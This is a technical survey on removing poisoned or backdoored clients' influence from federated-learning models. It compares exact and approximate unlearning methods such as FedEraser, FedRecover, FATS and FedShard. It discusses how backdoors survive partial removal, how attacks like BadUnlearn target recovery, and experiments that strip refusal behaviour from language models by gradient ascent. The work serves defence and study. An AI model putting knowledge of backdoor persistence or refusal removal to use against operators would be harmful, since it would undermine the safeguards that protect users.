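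One of the four methods came with a certified bound, and the researchers varied the noise it added from 0.00001 to 0.1. With 1,000 photographs removed, the observer was right every time at every noise level. Such a bound limits only how far the repaired model can be from the retrained one, and the method tended to leave the repaired model on the side nearest the original. The observer could use that direction as a clue, however close the repaired and retrained models were.

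The game's assumption is realistic in federated learning, because the server sends the shared model to the clients and an attacker can keep a copy. This matters a great deal for privacy, since comparing the model before and after the removal may reveal the deleted data. It matters less for poisoning, because detecting that the operator used a shortcut doesn't restore the attacker's backdoor.

### Why the order of training matters

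Yu and colleagues proved a different limit, which concerns behaviour. They studied local methods, which change the model using only gradients computed on the data to be removed. The simplest is gradient ascent, which moves the parameters to increase the loss on those data.

Their theorem concerns linear regression with more parameters than the data can determine. Two models train on the same two data sets in opposite orders. Each stage includes a penalty for moving away from the previous result, so the order leaves a trace in the parameters. Both models then undergo the same gradient ascent. If Δ_0 is the difference between them at the start, the difference after t steps is

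Δ_t = (I + ηH)^t · Δ_0

where H is the Hessian of the loss on the data to be removed. In ordinary training, the corresponding factor is I − ηH, which can shrink a gap. Ascent reverses the sign and widens it. After an initial period, the average squared difference in the models' predictions is at least C(1 + ρ)^{2t}, where C and ρ are positive constants that depend on the data and the step size.

In the one-parameter example, the attacker's loss is ½(w − 10)², so an ascent step with a learning rate of 0.5 multiplies the distance from 10 by 1.5. A model at 3.5 moves to 0.25 on the first step, overshooting the clean value of 0.875, and to −4.6 on the second. If a different order of training had left the model at 3.7, the gap of 0.2 between the two models would grow to 11.5 in ten steps.

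Two models that drift apart cannot both stay close to the same retrained model, so a local method that ignores the order must eventually fail for at least one of them. This assumes that both models share a single target. If retraining also followed the two different orders, there could be two targets, and the growing gap alone would not prove failure. But a method that ignores the order would still have no basis for selecting the right target.

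Yu and colleagues looked for the same effect in five language models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model further in four stages, which covered following instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They varied whether the refusal stage came first, second, third or last. They then tried to remove the refusals with gradient ascent and two variants that limit its side effects.

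The results depended heavily on the order of the training stages. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusal stage came first and by 2.9 when it came last. In nearly all combinations of model and method, removal was slowest when the model had just learned the material. The effect on accuracy at school mathematics problems could differ by more than 20 percentage points between orders. The experiments did not measure which order ended closest to a retrained model.

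Order could also matter in federated learning, where attackers may join early or late and the mixture of clients may change during training. The result covers methods that use only gradients on the data to be removed and not the model's history. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use the remaining data, prepare for removal during training, or rely on certified procedures with more access. The result also doesn't apply to a server that uses a full record of the training rounds, because that record contains the order.

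### Methods that see only the data to be removed

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) asks whether a method could succeed with only the trained model and the data to be removed. The method may use any calculation, but it has no access to the remaining data, earlier versions of the model or stored updates.

What counts as having removed a contribution depends on how the model was trained. Suppose training takes the median of three values. The sets {4, 5, 6} and {0, 5, 6} both give 5. After removing the value 5, the median of the first set is still 5, but the median of the second is 3. A method given only the model (5) and the removed value (5) has the same inputs in both cases, so it cannot give the right result for both.

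Removing a known value from an average, by contrast, requires only the number of values, not the other values themselves. If three values average 4 and one of them is 10, the other two must average 1.

Radić and colleagues turn this into a general lower bound. Suppose N data sets produce the same trained model, but retraining without the same examples gives models that are far apart. A method must then use one distribution of outputs for all N cases. It can't put high probability near every retrained model, so its ε must be at least roughly log N for its outputs to remain useful. For support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, the retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart, and no useful method of this kind can guarantee any fixed ε for all data sets, even when only one example is removed.

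They also calculate how much information a model would have to store for such removal to work. One example is a classifier that divides numbers at a threshold and keeps only the lowest positive example. With n training examples drawn from N possible values, the ordinary model contains log(N/n) bits of information about the data. Supporting the removal of up to m examples requires on the order of m·log(N/n) bits. With a million possible values, 1,000 examples and up to 100 removals, that is roughly 1,000 bits instead of 10, if the approximation error is negligible.

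These are worst-case results for a guarantee that must hold for every data set and request. A method may still work on a particular model, and a model that stored all its training data could support any removal. Radić and colleagues leave open what the bounds imply for large modern networks. The information an operator needs for a repair may be gone unless the server saved it during training.

### Untraining and unlearning

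All these standards take the retrained model as the ideal. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the right ideal for only one of two problems that researchers have confused.

Untraining reverses the effect of training on particular examples. If D is all the training data and F is the set of examples to be removed, the target is a model trained on D without F. Unlearning, as the term is used here, removes the whole behaviour that those examples represent. Its target is a model trained on D without F_full, which contains every example of that behaviour, including those nobody has identified. The two targets are the same when F contains every example of the behaviour.

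Otherwise untraining and unlearning can be very different. If F contains ten ordinary pictures of cats and D contains thousands more, untraining should leave the model almost unchanged, because it would have learned to recognise cats anyway. Using those ten pictures to unlearn cats would require a large change.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", reserves that term for removing the influence of a precisely specified data set, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. It describes changes in behaviour as useful but "not equivalent". Both papers separate the two goals, though they disagree about the terms.

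### Which one does a victim of poisoning need?

Triantafillou and colleagues classify the removal of backdoors and partly discovered poison as unlearning, mainly because the operator wants the harmful behaviour gone, whichever examples caused it. Untraining, like retraining, could leave the backdoor in place if the server had missed any attackers. Triantafillou and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which methods designed for fully identified bad data failed badly when only part of it was known.

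Besides missed attackers, another possible cause is duplicates or near-duplicates in the remaining data. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites evidence that these can preserve a behaviour even after exact retraining. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) goes further. It questions whether the retrained model is a "golden baseline" and argues for controlling what models output.

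The argument for untraining is that it requires only a list of attackers. If the list is complete, untraining removes all their influence, including any backdoor that nobody has noticed. To unlearn a behaviour, by contrast, the operator must be able to describe it or supply representative examples. A server in federated learning never sees the attackers' data and may not know the trigger, and an untargeted attack may cause only a general loss of accuracy, with no single behaviour to remove.

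Unlearning is also harder to define and check. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a few examples do not determine which behaviour should be removed, and that it may be impossible to list every instance of that behaviour. Removal may also affect only the examples supplied. Yu and colleagues trained a small language model to give two differently worded unsafe answers to the same requests, then used gradient ascent to remove one wording. In four of six training orders, the other wording survived. Similarly, a slightly altered trigger could still activate a backdoor after unlearning.

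The choice therefore depends on what the operator has found. If the operator has a reliable list of attackers but doesn't know the trigger, untraining is the better goal because it doesn't require guessing what they planted. An operator who knows the trigger but has an incomplete list needs to remove the behaviour itself, and even a perfect match to the retrained model would not be enough.

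## How can removal be made exact, and what does it cost?

An operator can remove a client's influence exactly without repeating all of the training if some of the training never depended on that client. The server keeps that part and repeats the rest with the retained clients.

*FedShard* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states two conditions for reusing a stored model after a client is removed. The client must have supplied none of the model's training data, and must not have affected the earlier model from which that training started. Ordinary federated learning breaks the second condition in every round after the attacker's first, because each round starts from the previous round's model. Exact methods therefore change how the model is trained.

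### Sharding

The best-known design is SISA, short for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated", which Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2021 for data held in one place. The operator divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, adding the shard's data one slice at a time and saving the model before each slice. The models then vote on each prediction. To remove an example, the operator returns to the model saved before that example's slice and retrains that shard's model from there without the example.

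The same idea works with clients. Suppose 100 clients form 10 shards, and each shard trains its own model by federated learning. If one client turns out to be malicious, the operator retrains only that shard's model, which takes about a tenth of the computation of full retraining. The other nine models are clean. However, each model is trained on only a tenth of the data, and every prediction requires running all ten models.

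FedShard produces a single model by merging the shards in stages:

1. The server groups the clients into small shards and trains a model in each.
2. It merges every R shards into a larger one, averages their models, and trains the result further with all the clients in the new shard.
3. It repeats this until one shard contains every client, saving each shard's model along the way.
4. To remove a client, it retrains the one shard per stage that contained the client. At each merge, it combines the retrained model with the saved models of the other shards.

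Wen and colleagues prove by induction that this is enough. In the first stage, only one shard trains on the client's data. That shard merges into only one shard of the next stage, so the others still have clean data and a clean starting model. The same holds at every later stage.

If 32 clients merge in pairs, there are five stages, with shards of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 clients. Suppose every stage lasts equally long, and count one client's work in one stage as one unit. Training takes 5 × 32 = 160 units, and removing a client takes 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62, which is 2.6 times faster. For n clients and P stages, the speed-up is

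(R − 1)/R · n/(n − 1) · P

More than half of the 62 units fall in the last stage, which involves every client. So the operator still needs all the retained clients to return, as in full retraining.

FedShard reached 64.1% accuracy in a test with 32 clients and small photographs in ten categories, compared with 62.9% for FedAvg. This required two additional algorithms, because with plain merging the accuracy collapsed after each merge. The first algorithm merges shards whose updates point in different directions, and on its own it brought accuracy to 56.3%. The second gives more rounds to shards whose clients send similar updates.

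These algorithms also weaken the claim of exactness. The server uses updates from all clients, including any attackers, to choose the merges and the numbers of rounds, and it reuses those choices during removal. If it made them again without the attacker, it might group the clients differently. The result matches only a retraining run with the same groups and round counts, which the attacker may have influenced. Choosing them at random would prevent this but could bring back the loss of accuracy.

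### Several attackers at once

Sharding saves most when removals are rare, as privacy requests may be. With 10 separate shards and clients assigned at random, one attacker spoils 10% of the shards. Each further attacker has a 90% chance of missing any given shard, so m attackers spoil an expected share of 1 − 0.9^m:

| Attackers | Shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
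| 20 | 88% |

Using more shards helps only if each one has fewer clients. If a fraction f of all clients are malicious and each shard has s clients, the expected share of shards with at least one malicious client is roughly 1 − (1 − f)^s. With a fifth of clients malicious and ten clients per shard, this is 89%, however many shards there are.

FedShard also saves less work as the number of attackers grows. With 512 clients merging in pairs, removing one client repeats 22% of the original work. By the same calculation, removing 20 randomly placed attackers would repeat about 63%, and removing 102, a fifth of the clients, would repeat about 86%.

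The computation needed depends heavily on which shards the attackers are in. If they all start in the same shard, removing all of them takes no more computation than removing one. An operator who suspects that fake clients enrol in batches could assign clients that enrolled at about the same time to the same shard, although attackers could respond by spreading out their enrolments.

### Drawing each client rarely

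Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Efficient and Provable Federated Unlearning*, reduce the chance that a client affects the model at all. Their method, FATS, is a version of FedAvg in which the server draws k of the n clients at random in each of T rounds. The expected number of times it draws a given client is

ρ = kT/n

and the operator chooses k and T to keep ρ below one. To remove a client, the server looks up the first round in which it drew that client. If there is none, the model stays as it is. Otherwise, the server restores the model from the start of that round and continues from there, drawing only from the retained clients.

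This is exact because a random draw from 100 clients that misses the attacker has the same distribution as a draw from the other 99. Tao and colleagues use total variation distance to limit how often a removal needs new computation. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same set of results under two training procedures. In FATS, the distance between training with and without a given client is at most ρ. If ρ is 0.1, a removal needs new computation at most one time in ten. For w removals, the chance that at least one needs new computation is at most ρw.

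A low ρ also means that many clients contribute nothing. At ρ = 0.5, the server never draws about 61% of them. Tao and colleagues prove a bound on the training error that includes a term longer training can't remove. The size of that term depends on a separate setting that limits how often training uses any single example, not on ρ. In experiments on six data sets, FATS was at least comparable to FedAvg in accuracy before removal. On pictures of clothing, accuracy levelled off once ρ passed 0.5, while removal time kept rising. On a handwriting data set, removal with FATS took, on average, less than half as long as retraining, even at its slowest setting.

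Wen and colleagues timed both methods on the ten-category photographs. The table shows the average number of seconds needed to remove a client.

| Clients | Retraining | FATS | FedShard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 763 | 526 | 562 |
| 64 | 1,588 | 1,069 | 1,042 |
| 256 | 6,133 | 4,227 | 2,295 |
| 512 | 13,459 | 8,404 | 3,361 |

FedShard was between 1.3 and 6.2 times faster than retraining across all the data sets tested. The amount of retraining FATS needed varied much more from client to client, because it depends on when the server first selected the client.

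FATS is less useful against attackers than these averages suggest. Much of its saving comes from clients that the server never drew, but a server that identifies an attacker from its updates must have drawn it. The server can then reuse only the rounds before the attacker first appeared. If it drew one attacker once, at a random time, it would have to repeat half of the training on average. If it drew 20 attackers once each, the first would on average appear about 1/21 of the way through, so the server would repeat about 95% of the training.

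FATS also has to store the model from every round. Tao and colleagues describe a version that stores only a record of which clients took part, and retrains from scratch if the removed client is among them. After an attack, this version would nearly always need full retraining.

Yin and colleagues extend the approach by reusing some updates that the removed data did affect. Each client adds random noise to its updates, so the same noisy value could have arisen with or without a particular example. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the recorded value is 1.5, and the value before noise was 1.0 with the example and would have been 0.6 without it. The recorded value is 76% as likely without the example as with it, so the client keeps it with probability 0.76. Otherwise, the client reflects it around 0.8, the midpoint between 1.0 and 0.6, which gives 0.1, and training resumes from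 there. The resulting value has exactly the distribution it would have had without the example. In experiments, the approach cut total removal time by up to 56.1%. However, it removes individual examples, not whole clients.

### Rounding small changes away

*Exact-Fun* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2023) rounds the model so that small changes disappear. After each training round, the server rounds every parameter to the nearest multiple of a step size α and sends the result to the clients. With α = 0.1, for example, 0.62 becomes 0.6.

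When a client asks to delete some of its data, it recalculates its first update without them. The server corrects the average and rounds again. If the corrected value is 0.64, the rounded model is still 0.6. Every client then starts the next round from the same model as before, so the other clients' updates remain valid, and the server checks the next round. If the corrected value is 0.66, the rounded model becomes 0.7, and the server has to retrain from that round onwards.

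A larger α makes retraining less likely, but the model less accurate. The bound on the extra loss grows with α² times the number of parameters. Xiong and colleagues measured these speed-ups over retraining on clothing pictures, with the share of data to be deleted set at 10%:

| Step size α | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 2.0 |
| 0.005 | 6.5 |
| 0.01 | 13.4 |
| 0.02 | 11,863 |

With α = 0.01, deleting 5% gave a speed-up of 10,620, but deleting 20% gave only 2.1. The very large speed-ups occur when the deletion changes no rounded model, so the server has nothing to retrain.

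These removals may not have been exact. Xiong and colleagues report that when no retraining took place, the model's accuracy on the deleted data differed considerably from the retrained model's. This shouldn't happen if both models use the same rounding and starting parameters, so either the researchers trained the comparison model differently or the check missed some influence. Their formula does leave some influence behind, because the corrected average still includes the client's old model, with a weight equal to the deleted examples' share of all training data. If a client deletes 100 of the 50,000 training examples, the weight is 0.2%.

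The chance of retraining also rises steeply with the size of the model, because one parameter that rounds differently is enough to trigger it. If the deletion can change the model by at most B, and B is less than α, Xiong and colleagues calculate the probability for d parameters as

1 − (1 − B/(2α))^d

If B is a tenth of α, this is 5% for one parameter and 99.4% for 100.

Xiong and colleagues' method excludes the case where a whole client leaves. A server could adapt it to that case by storing every client's updates and recalculating each average without the attacker. If every rounded model stayed the same, the attack would have had no effect on the model, so a successful attack would always force retraining from the first round in which it changed the rounded model.

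### Whether the proofs cover dishonest clients

The arguments for sharding and FATS hold whatever the attacker sends, because the server reuses only results produced before the attacker first took part or without its involvement. Tao and colleagues' formal model gives each client a fixed data set, so it doesn't cover a client that invents its updates. But their reasoning about removing a whole client depends on the server's random draws, not on the client's honesty.

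When Yin and colleagues prove exactness for a series of removal requests, they also assume that the requests are non-adaptive, meaning that they don't depend on how training turned out. Requests based on detecting attackers are adaptive, because the server examines the training run to decide whom to remove. Suppose a detector recognises an attacker only if a particular honest hospital took part before the attacker did. The rounds FATS keeps would then always include that hospital, whereas a retrained model might not have used it so early. The two distributions would differ, so the removal would not be exact. This probably matters little for security, because the rounds the server keeps still contain nothing from the attacker.

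Exact-Fun and the noise method of Yin and colleagues depend more directly on honesty, because the client whose data are being removed calculates the correction. A malicious client could report that the deletion changes nothing, and its influence would stay in the model.

### Models that don't depend on the order of training

Removing many attackers can be cheap if the model has an exact formula for its solution. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) uses such a model. It keeps a large pretrained network fixed and trains only a final layer by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. If X_i contains the network's outputs for client i's examples and Y_i their labels, the best weights are

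W = (Σ_i X_iᵀX_i + λI)⁻¹ · Σ_i X_iᵀY_i

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each client's data enter only through two sums, so a server that has stored every client's sums can leave out the attackers' and solve the equation again. Removing 20 attackers takes one new solution, with no further work from the retained clients. Even invented sums leave no trace, because no client's sums depend on another's. The price is a less flexible model, since only the last layer learns from the clients. The attackers must also have had no part in training the fixed network.

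An operator can use these designs only if they choose one before training begins. If the operator trained the model in the ordinary way and an attacker took part in the first round, the server cannot reuse any later model.

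## Can the server reconstruct the clean model from its records?

During ordinary training, a server may save the shared model from each round and the update each client sent. Replaying the remaining clients' saved updates unchanged can ruin the model, because the clients computed them on models that the attacker had altered. Several methods therefore correct the saved updates before reusing them, aiming to rebuild the model with much less work from the clients than retraining would take.

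### FedEraser: old lengths, new directions

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, introduced the first of these methods, FedEraser. During training, the server saves every client's update once every Δt rounds. To remove a client, it returns to the initial model and works through the saved rounds in order:

1. The server sends the current rebuilt model to the retained clients.
2. Each client trains on it briefly and returns a fresh update, Û.
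3. The server combines the length of the client's saved update U with the direction of the fresh one: Ũ = ‖U‖ · Û/‖Û‖.
4. It averages these combined updates and adds the result to the model.

The first saved round needs no fresh training, because the removed client had not yet affected the model when the others computed their updates.

Clients do less work than in retraining because they train in fewer rounds and train less in each. With Δt = 2 and half the usual local training per round, they do a quarter of the work.

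The saved lengths still carry some of the attacker's influence, as the one-parameter example shows. In round 2, the two honest clients originally sent gradients of 2 and 0. From the rebuilt model at 0.5, they would now send 0.5 and −1.5. FedEraser combines the saved lengths with the new signs, which gives 2 and 0 again, so the model moves to 0 when it should move to 0.75. After round 3 it stands at 0.25, which is better than the −1.0 that replay produces but well short of the clean value of 0.875. A single parameter is a hard test because its direction is only a plus or a minus, while in a large model the direction contains far more of the information.

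Liu, Ma and colleagues tested FedEraser with 20 clients on census records, shopping records, handwritten digits and small photographs. On average, its accuracy was within 0.61% of retraining. On the photographs, it reached 56.2% accuracy, compared with 40.8% for plain replay. It took 751 seconds, while retraining took 3,010. Membership inference worked about as well against its models as against retrained ones. However, the removed client was ordinary, so these tests don't show whether FedEraser removes an attack's influence.

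A longer interval saves more time but may leave more of the removed client's influence in the model. On the shopping records, raising Δt from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on that client's data from 81.3% to 93.7%, which Liu, Ma and colleagues suggest may indicate remaining influence. But accuracy on unseen test data rose almost as much, from 80.1% to 92.1%, so the model may just have improved overall.

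### FedRecover: estimating what each client would have sent

FedEraser needs the retained clients to train in nearly every saved round. FedRecover, the method of Cao and colleagues, replaces most of that training with calculations on the server. The server saves every shared model w̄_t and every client's update ḡ_t. It then starts again from the initial model and goes through all the rounds, estimating in each one what every retained client would have sent from the rebuilt model ŵ_t:

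ĝ_t = ḡ_t + H_t(ŵ_t − w̄_t)

The saved update ḡ_t is the client's gradient at the original model. The second term is how much that gradient changes from the original model to the rebuilt one. H_t is the client's Hessian, averaged along the straight line between the two models.

With the correct H_t, the estimate is exact. The Hessian at each point on the line gives the rate at which the gradient changes there, and adding up these changes from one end to the other gives the whole difference. This requires the gradient to change smoothly and the client to use the same data at both ends. If clients train on random batches, as they did in the experiments, the saved gradient also depends on which examples happened to be in its batch.

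In the one-parameter example, every client's second derivative is 1, so the server only has to add ŵ − w̄ to each saved gradient:

| Round | Original model w̄ | Rebuilt model ŵ | Saved gradients | ŵ − w̄ | Estimated gradients | Rebuilt model after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, −2 | 0 | 0, −2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2, 0 | −1.5 | 0.5, −1.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 3, 1 | −2.25 | 0.75, −1.25 | 0.875 |

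The result is exactly the model that retraining would produce, with no further work from the honest clients. The correction also restores the feedback that replay lacks. If the rebuilt model's parameters drift too high, the estimated gradients rise too and push the parameters back down.

The server estimates each client's update separately, so it can combine the estimates with any aggregation rule. This matters for the median, because an attacker can shift the model under that rule without contributing any value the server could subtract.

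### Approximating the Hessian from past differences

The server can't calculate the Hessian for a real model because it doesn't have the clients' data. It couldn't store one either, because a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and FedRecover would need a separate one for each client.

FedRecover uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that estimates the effect of a Hessian from a few past observations. Whenever a client computes a true gradient g at the rebuilt model, the server records two differences:

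Δw = ŵ − w̄ and Δg = g − ḡ

Together they show how much the client's gradient changed when the model moved by Δw. If the model has one parameter, a single pair is enough to calculate the second derivative. In round 2 of the example, the second honest client's gradient would change from 0 to −1.5 when the model moved by −1.5, so the second derivative is −1.5/−1.5 = 1.

With many parameters, a few pairs reveal the curvature in only a few directions. By default, FedRecover keeps the last two pairs for each client. The algorithm first assumes that the loss curves equally in all directions, by an amount taken from a recent pair:

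σ = (Δg · Δw)/(Δw · Δw)

It then adjusts this first guess to fit the recorded differences. The server computes only the matrix's product with the vector ŵ − w̄, without writing out the full matrix.

The estimate can be poor in directions that the pairs don't cover. Suppose a loss has a curvature of 1 along one parameter and 10 along another, and the only recorded difference lies along the first. The algorithm then estimates a curvature of 1 for both. If the rebuilt model differs from the original by 0.1 in the second parameter, the server corrects the gradient by 0.1 instead of 1.

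The server also needs a separate approximate Hessian for each client. FLDetector, the detection method that predicts clients' updates, uses one for all clients. When Cao and colleagues tried this for recovery, the rebuilt model could be almost as bad as random guessing.

### When the server still needs the clients

L-BFGS needs some true gradients, and estimation errors can build up over thousands of rounds. The server therefore asks the retained clients for exact updates on four occasions.

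- **Warm-up.** All clients compute exact updates in the first 20 rounds, which provides the first pairs of differences.
- **Periodic correction.** They do so again in every tenth round after that. This keeps the pairs up to date and puts an exact step between the estimated ones.
- **Abnormality fixing.** If any entry in a client's estimated update is larger than a threshold τ, the server asks that client for the exact update. To set τ, it finds for each original round the value that at most one in a million entries of the retained clients' updates exceeded, and takes the largest of these values.
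- **Final tuning.** All clients compute exact updates in the last five rounds, because a model that ends on an estimated step can be unstable.

These settings determine most of the saving. In a run of 2,000 rounds, warm-up takes 20 and final tuning takes 5. Of the 1,975 rounds in between, periodic correction takes 197. Each client therefore computes 222 updates instead of 2,000, a saving of 88.9%. Abnormality fixing adds a few more updates. In one test with a backdoor, the savings for individual clients ranged from 88.5% to 88.9%, so no client computed more than about eight extra updates.

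Cao and colleagues left out one step at a time while repairing models damaged by the Trim attack. The table shows the resulting test error rates.

| Version | Digits | Shopping records |
|---|---|---|
| No periodic correction | 37% | 35% |
| No abnormality fixing | 26% | 14% |
| No final tuning | 9% | 18% |
| All four steps | 7% | 13% |

Abnormality fixing is a small share of the work, but it matters a lot because a few badly wrong estimates are apparently enough to spoil the digit classifier.

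### How far the result can be from retraining

Cao and colleagues prove an upper bound on the distance between the rebuilt model ŵ_t and the retrained model w_t. The bound depends on the constants μ, the smallest upward curvature of any client's loss in any direction, and M, the largest error in any estimated update.

In each round, a correct gradient step multiplies the distance between the two models by at most √(1 − ημ), and estimation errors add at most ηM. Applying this t times gives

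‖ŵ_t − w_t‖ ≤ ρ^t · ‖ŵ_0 − w_0‖ + ηM · (1 − ρ^t)/(1 − ρ), where ρ = √(1 − ημ)

The first term disappears if both runs start from the same parameters, and otherwise shrinks as training goes on. The second term approaches

ηM/(1 − √(1 − ημ))

When ημ is small, the square root is close to 1 − ημ/2, so the limit is roughly 2M/μ. If the estimates are wrong by at most M = 0.01 and the loss curves upwards by at least μ = 0.1 everywhere, the rebuilt and retrained models end up no more than about 0.2 apart. If the estimates are exact, M is zero and the rebuilt model converges to the retrained one.

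The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Every client's loss is strongly convex, meaning that μ is greater than zero, and its gradient doesn't change too abruptly.
- The estimation error never exceeds M.
- The server has identified all the attackers.
- The server uses FedAvg with a sufficiently small learning rate and doesn't use abnormality fixing.

Neural networks violate the first assumption. Their loss curves downwards in some directions and is almost flat in others, so no positive μ satisfies it. As μ approaches zero, the limit 2M/μ grows without bound. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold for neural networks, the only kind of model they tested.

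The proof also takes the M in the second assumption as given, so it does not show how large M is. The estimates are likely to be worst when the rebuilt model is far from the original, because the curvature can change more between them. A damaging attack may well push the two models far apart, so M could be largest when recovery matters most.

### How well FedRecover worked on poisoned models

The evidence that FedRecover works on neural networks therefore comes from experiments. Cao and colleagues used the same four data sets, aggregation rules and attacks as in their test of plain replay, and made a fifth of the clients malicious by default. Each of the 30 real users in the smartphone movement data served as a client, and the other data sets had 100 simulated clients. In all the experiments, FedRecover's error rates and attack success rates were close to those of retraining.

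In the digit experiment with 40 attackers, FedRecover matched retraining on both measures. It cut the attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.01 and saved clients 88% of the work.

One possible explanation is that the exact rounds do all the work and the estimates contribute little. To check this, Cao and colleagues ran a version that kept the exact rounds but dropped the estimated ones. These were the results on digits:

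| Aggregation rule | Attack | Error, exact rounds only | Error, FedRecover | Attack success, exact rounds only | Attack success, FedRecover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Trim | 52% | 5% | – | – |
| Median | Trim | 67% | 8% | – | – |
| Trimmed mean | Trim | 61% | 7% | – | – |
| FedAvg | Backdoor | 52% | 6% | 18% | 0% |
| Median | Backdoor | 68% | 10% | 8% | 1% |
| Trimmed mean | Backdoor | 61% | 9% | 15% | 1% |

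The 222 exact rounds alone left the model barely trained, with an error rate above 50%. Adding the estimates reduced the error rate to 10% or less without requiring more work from clients.

An operator could also reduce the communication needed for retraining by asking clients to train on more batches in each round, so that fewer rounds are needed. With 50 batches per round, retraining required 35% less communication than FedRecover, but clients had to do more than 30 times as much computation. FedRecover therefore most clearly benefits clients with little computing power, such as phones.

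Correcting the server's estimates with exact updates every ten rounds was enough, but the error rate began to rise beyond a certain interval. After the Trim attack, FedRecover also saved clients less work when their data differed greatly, because more of the estimates exceeded the threshold. When the data differed most, FedRecover and retraining both had fairly high error rates, since the aggregation rules work badly on such data.

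A simpler repair is fine-tuning, which means training the poisoned model further on clean examples. This requires no saved updates or clients, but the server must have its own clean data. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned digit classifier for 100 passes over clean sets of different sizes. They needed about 1,000 examples to get results comparable to FedRecover's. The error rate was much higher when the clean set contained the ten digits in different proportions from the training data.

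For a task like reading digits, collecting 1,000 representative examples may be easier than saving every update, so fine-tuning deserves to be considered as more than a baseline. Fine-tuning is a weaker option for private messages or medical records, where the operator chose federated learning because it couldn't collect the data.

Attackers the server has missed can also send poisoned updates during FedRecover's exact rounds, when the server asks clients for updates. Wang and colleagues designed an attack, BadUnlearn, for this stage.

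### How much the server has to store

The saved updates take up n × T × d × b bytes, for n clients, T rounds, d parameters and b bytes per parameter. Saving the shared models adds only d × b bytes per round.

Wang and colleagues used up to 200 GB of storage for a small digit classifier trained by 100 clients over 2,000 rounds, and they consider this manageable for a modern server. Cao and colleagues also needed at most 200 GB. They estimate that a million clients, each taking part in 100 rounds, would require about 100 TB for ResNet-20, a small image classifier.

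Large language models need far more. With 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, one update takes 14 GB. For 100 clients and 2,000 rounds, the total is

100 × 2,000 × 14 GB = 2,800,000 GB

or 2.8 petabytes, 14,000 times as much as for the digit classifier. The server must save all of this before it knows whether an attack will happen.

When there are very many clients, the main obstacle may be how rarely each one takes part, rather than storage. In Google's Japanese keyboard run, each phone took part two or three times on average. FedRecover needs about that many exact updates from a client before it can estimate any. It is therefore better suited to a group of hospitals or banks that take part in most rounds.

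### Reducing the storage

The simplest way to save space is to store fewer updates. FedEraser halves the storage by saving updates every other round. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) selects clients as well as rounds. The server is more likely to save a client's update if it points in a similar direction to the change in the shared model, on the grounds that such updates contributed most.

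Lang, Helvits and Shlezinger (2025), in *Memory-Efficient Distributed Unlearning*, compress the updates instead. Their method, MEDU, works in three steps:

1. In each round, the server saves the updates of a random subset of clients.
2. For each of these clients, it saves only the groups of parameters whose updates have changed by more than a threshold since it last saved them.
3. It rounds the remaining values to a coarse grid. Before rounding, it adds random noise, which it can regenerate later from a stored seed and subtract again. This makes the rounding errors average out to zero.

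The method can reduce storage by a factor of 32 compared with eight-byte numbers, to about two bits per parameter. The language model above already uses only two bytes per parameter, so its records would shrink by a factor of eight, to 350 TB.

Lang and colleagues tested MEDU with plain replay, using 25 clients and 30 rounds. One client had labelled some sevens as ones in the digit test, or some aeroplanes as trucks in the photograph test. Replay removed the digit backdoor completely, but accuracy was lower than with retraining, by about 11% on digits and more than 20% on small photographs. Compression caused little of this loss, since replaying uncompressed updates did about as badly. When five clients then trained the photograph model for ten more rounds, its accuracy rose from about 49% after the first of those rounds to 67%, close to the 69.5% that retraining reached. Compression had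 reduced the records for this test to less than 5% of their original size.

Compression could do more harm in FedRecover. An error in a saved update carries over directly into the estimate ĝ = ḡ + H(ŵ − w̄). It also affects the differences Δg, which the server uses to work out the curvature. Where these differences are small, rounding errors could be larger than the differences themselves.

A more radical solution is to train with updates that are small to begin with. Yin and colleagues do this without computing gradients. A client shifts the whole model slightly in a random direction z, then by the same amount in the opposite direction, and measures the loss on an example both times. The difference gives the slope of the loss along z:

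(ℓ(w + μz) − ℓ(w − μz))/(2μ)

Here ℓ is the loss and μ is the size of the shift, not the curvature constant from FedRecover's bound. The direction comes from a random number generator, so anyone with its seed can recreate it. The server and clients share a fixed list of seeds, and an update is one number per seed, however large the model is. With 1,000 seeds and four bytes per number, an update would take 4 KB instead of 14 GB, and the 2.8 petabytes would shrink to 0.8 GB.

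This method only helps operators who choose it before training begins. Yin and colleagues keep the steps that the deleted data did not affect and have clients recompute the later ones, whereas FedRecover would estimate them.

Other methods avoid long records by changing the final model instead of rebuilding it. *FedUP* uses only the weights from the last round. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a short window of the malicious clients' updates.

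### The conflict with secure aggregation

FedEraser and FedRecover need each client's own updates, but some federated systems are designed to hide them from the server. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique, reveals only the combined update. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each altered update looks random by itself, but the random numbers cancel when the server adds all the updates.

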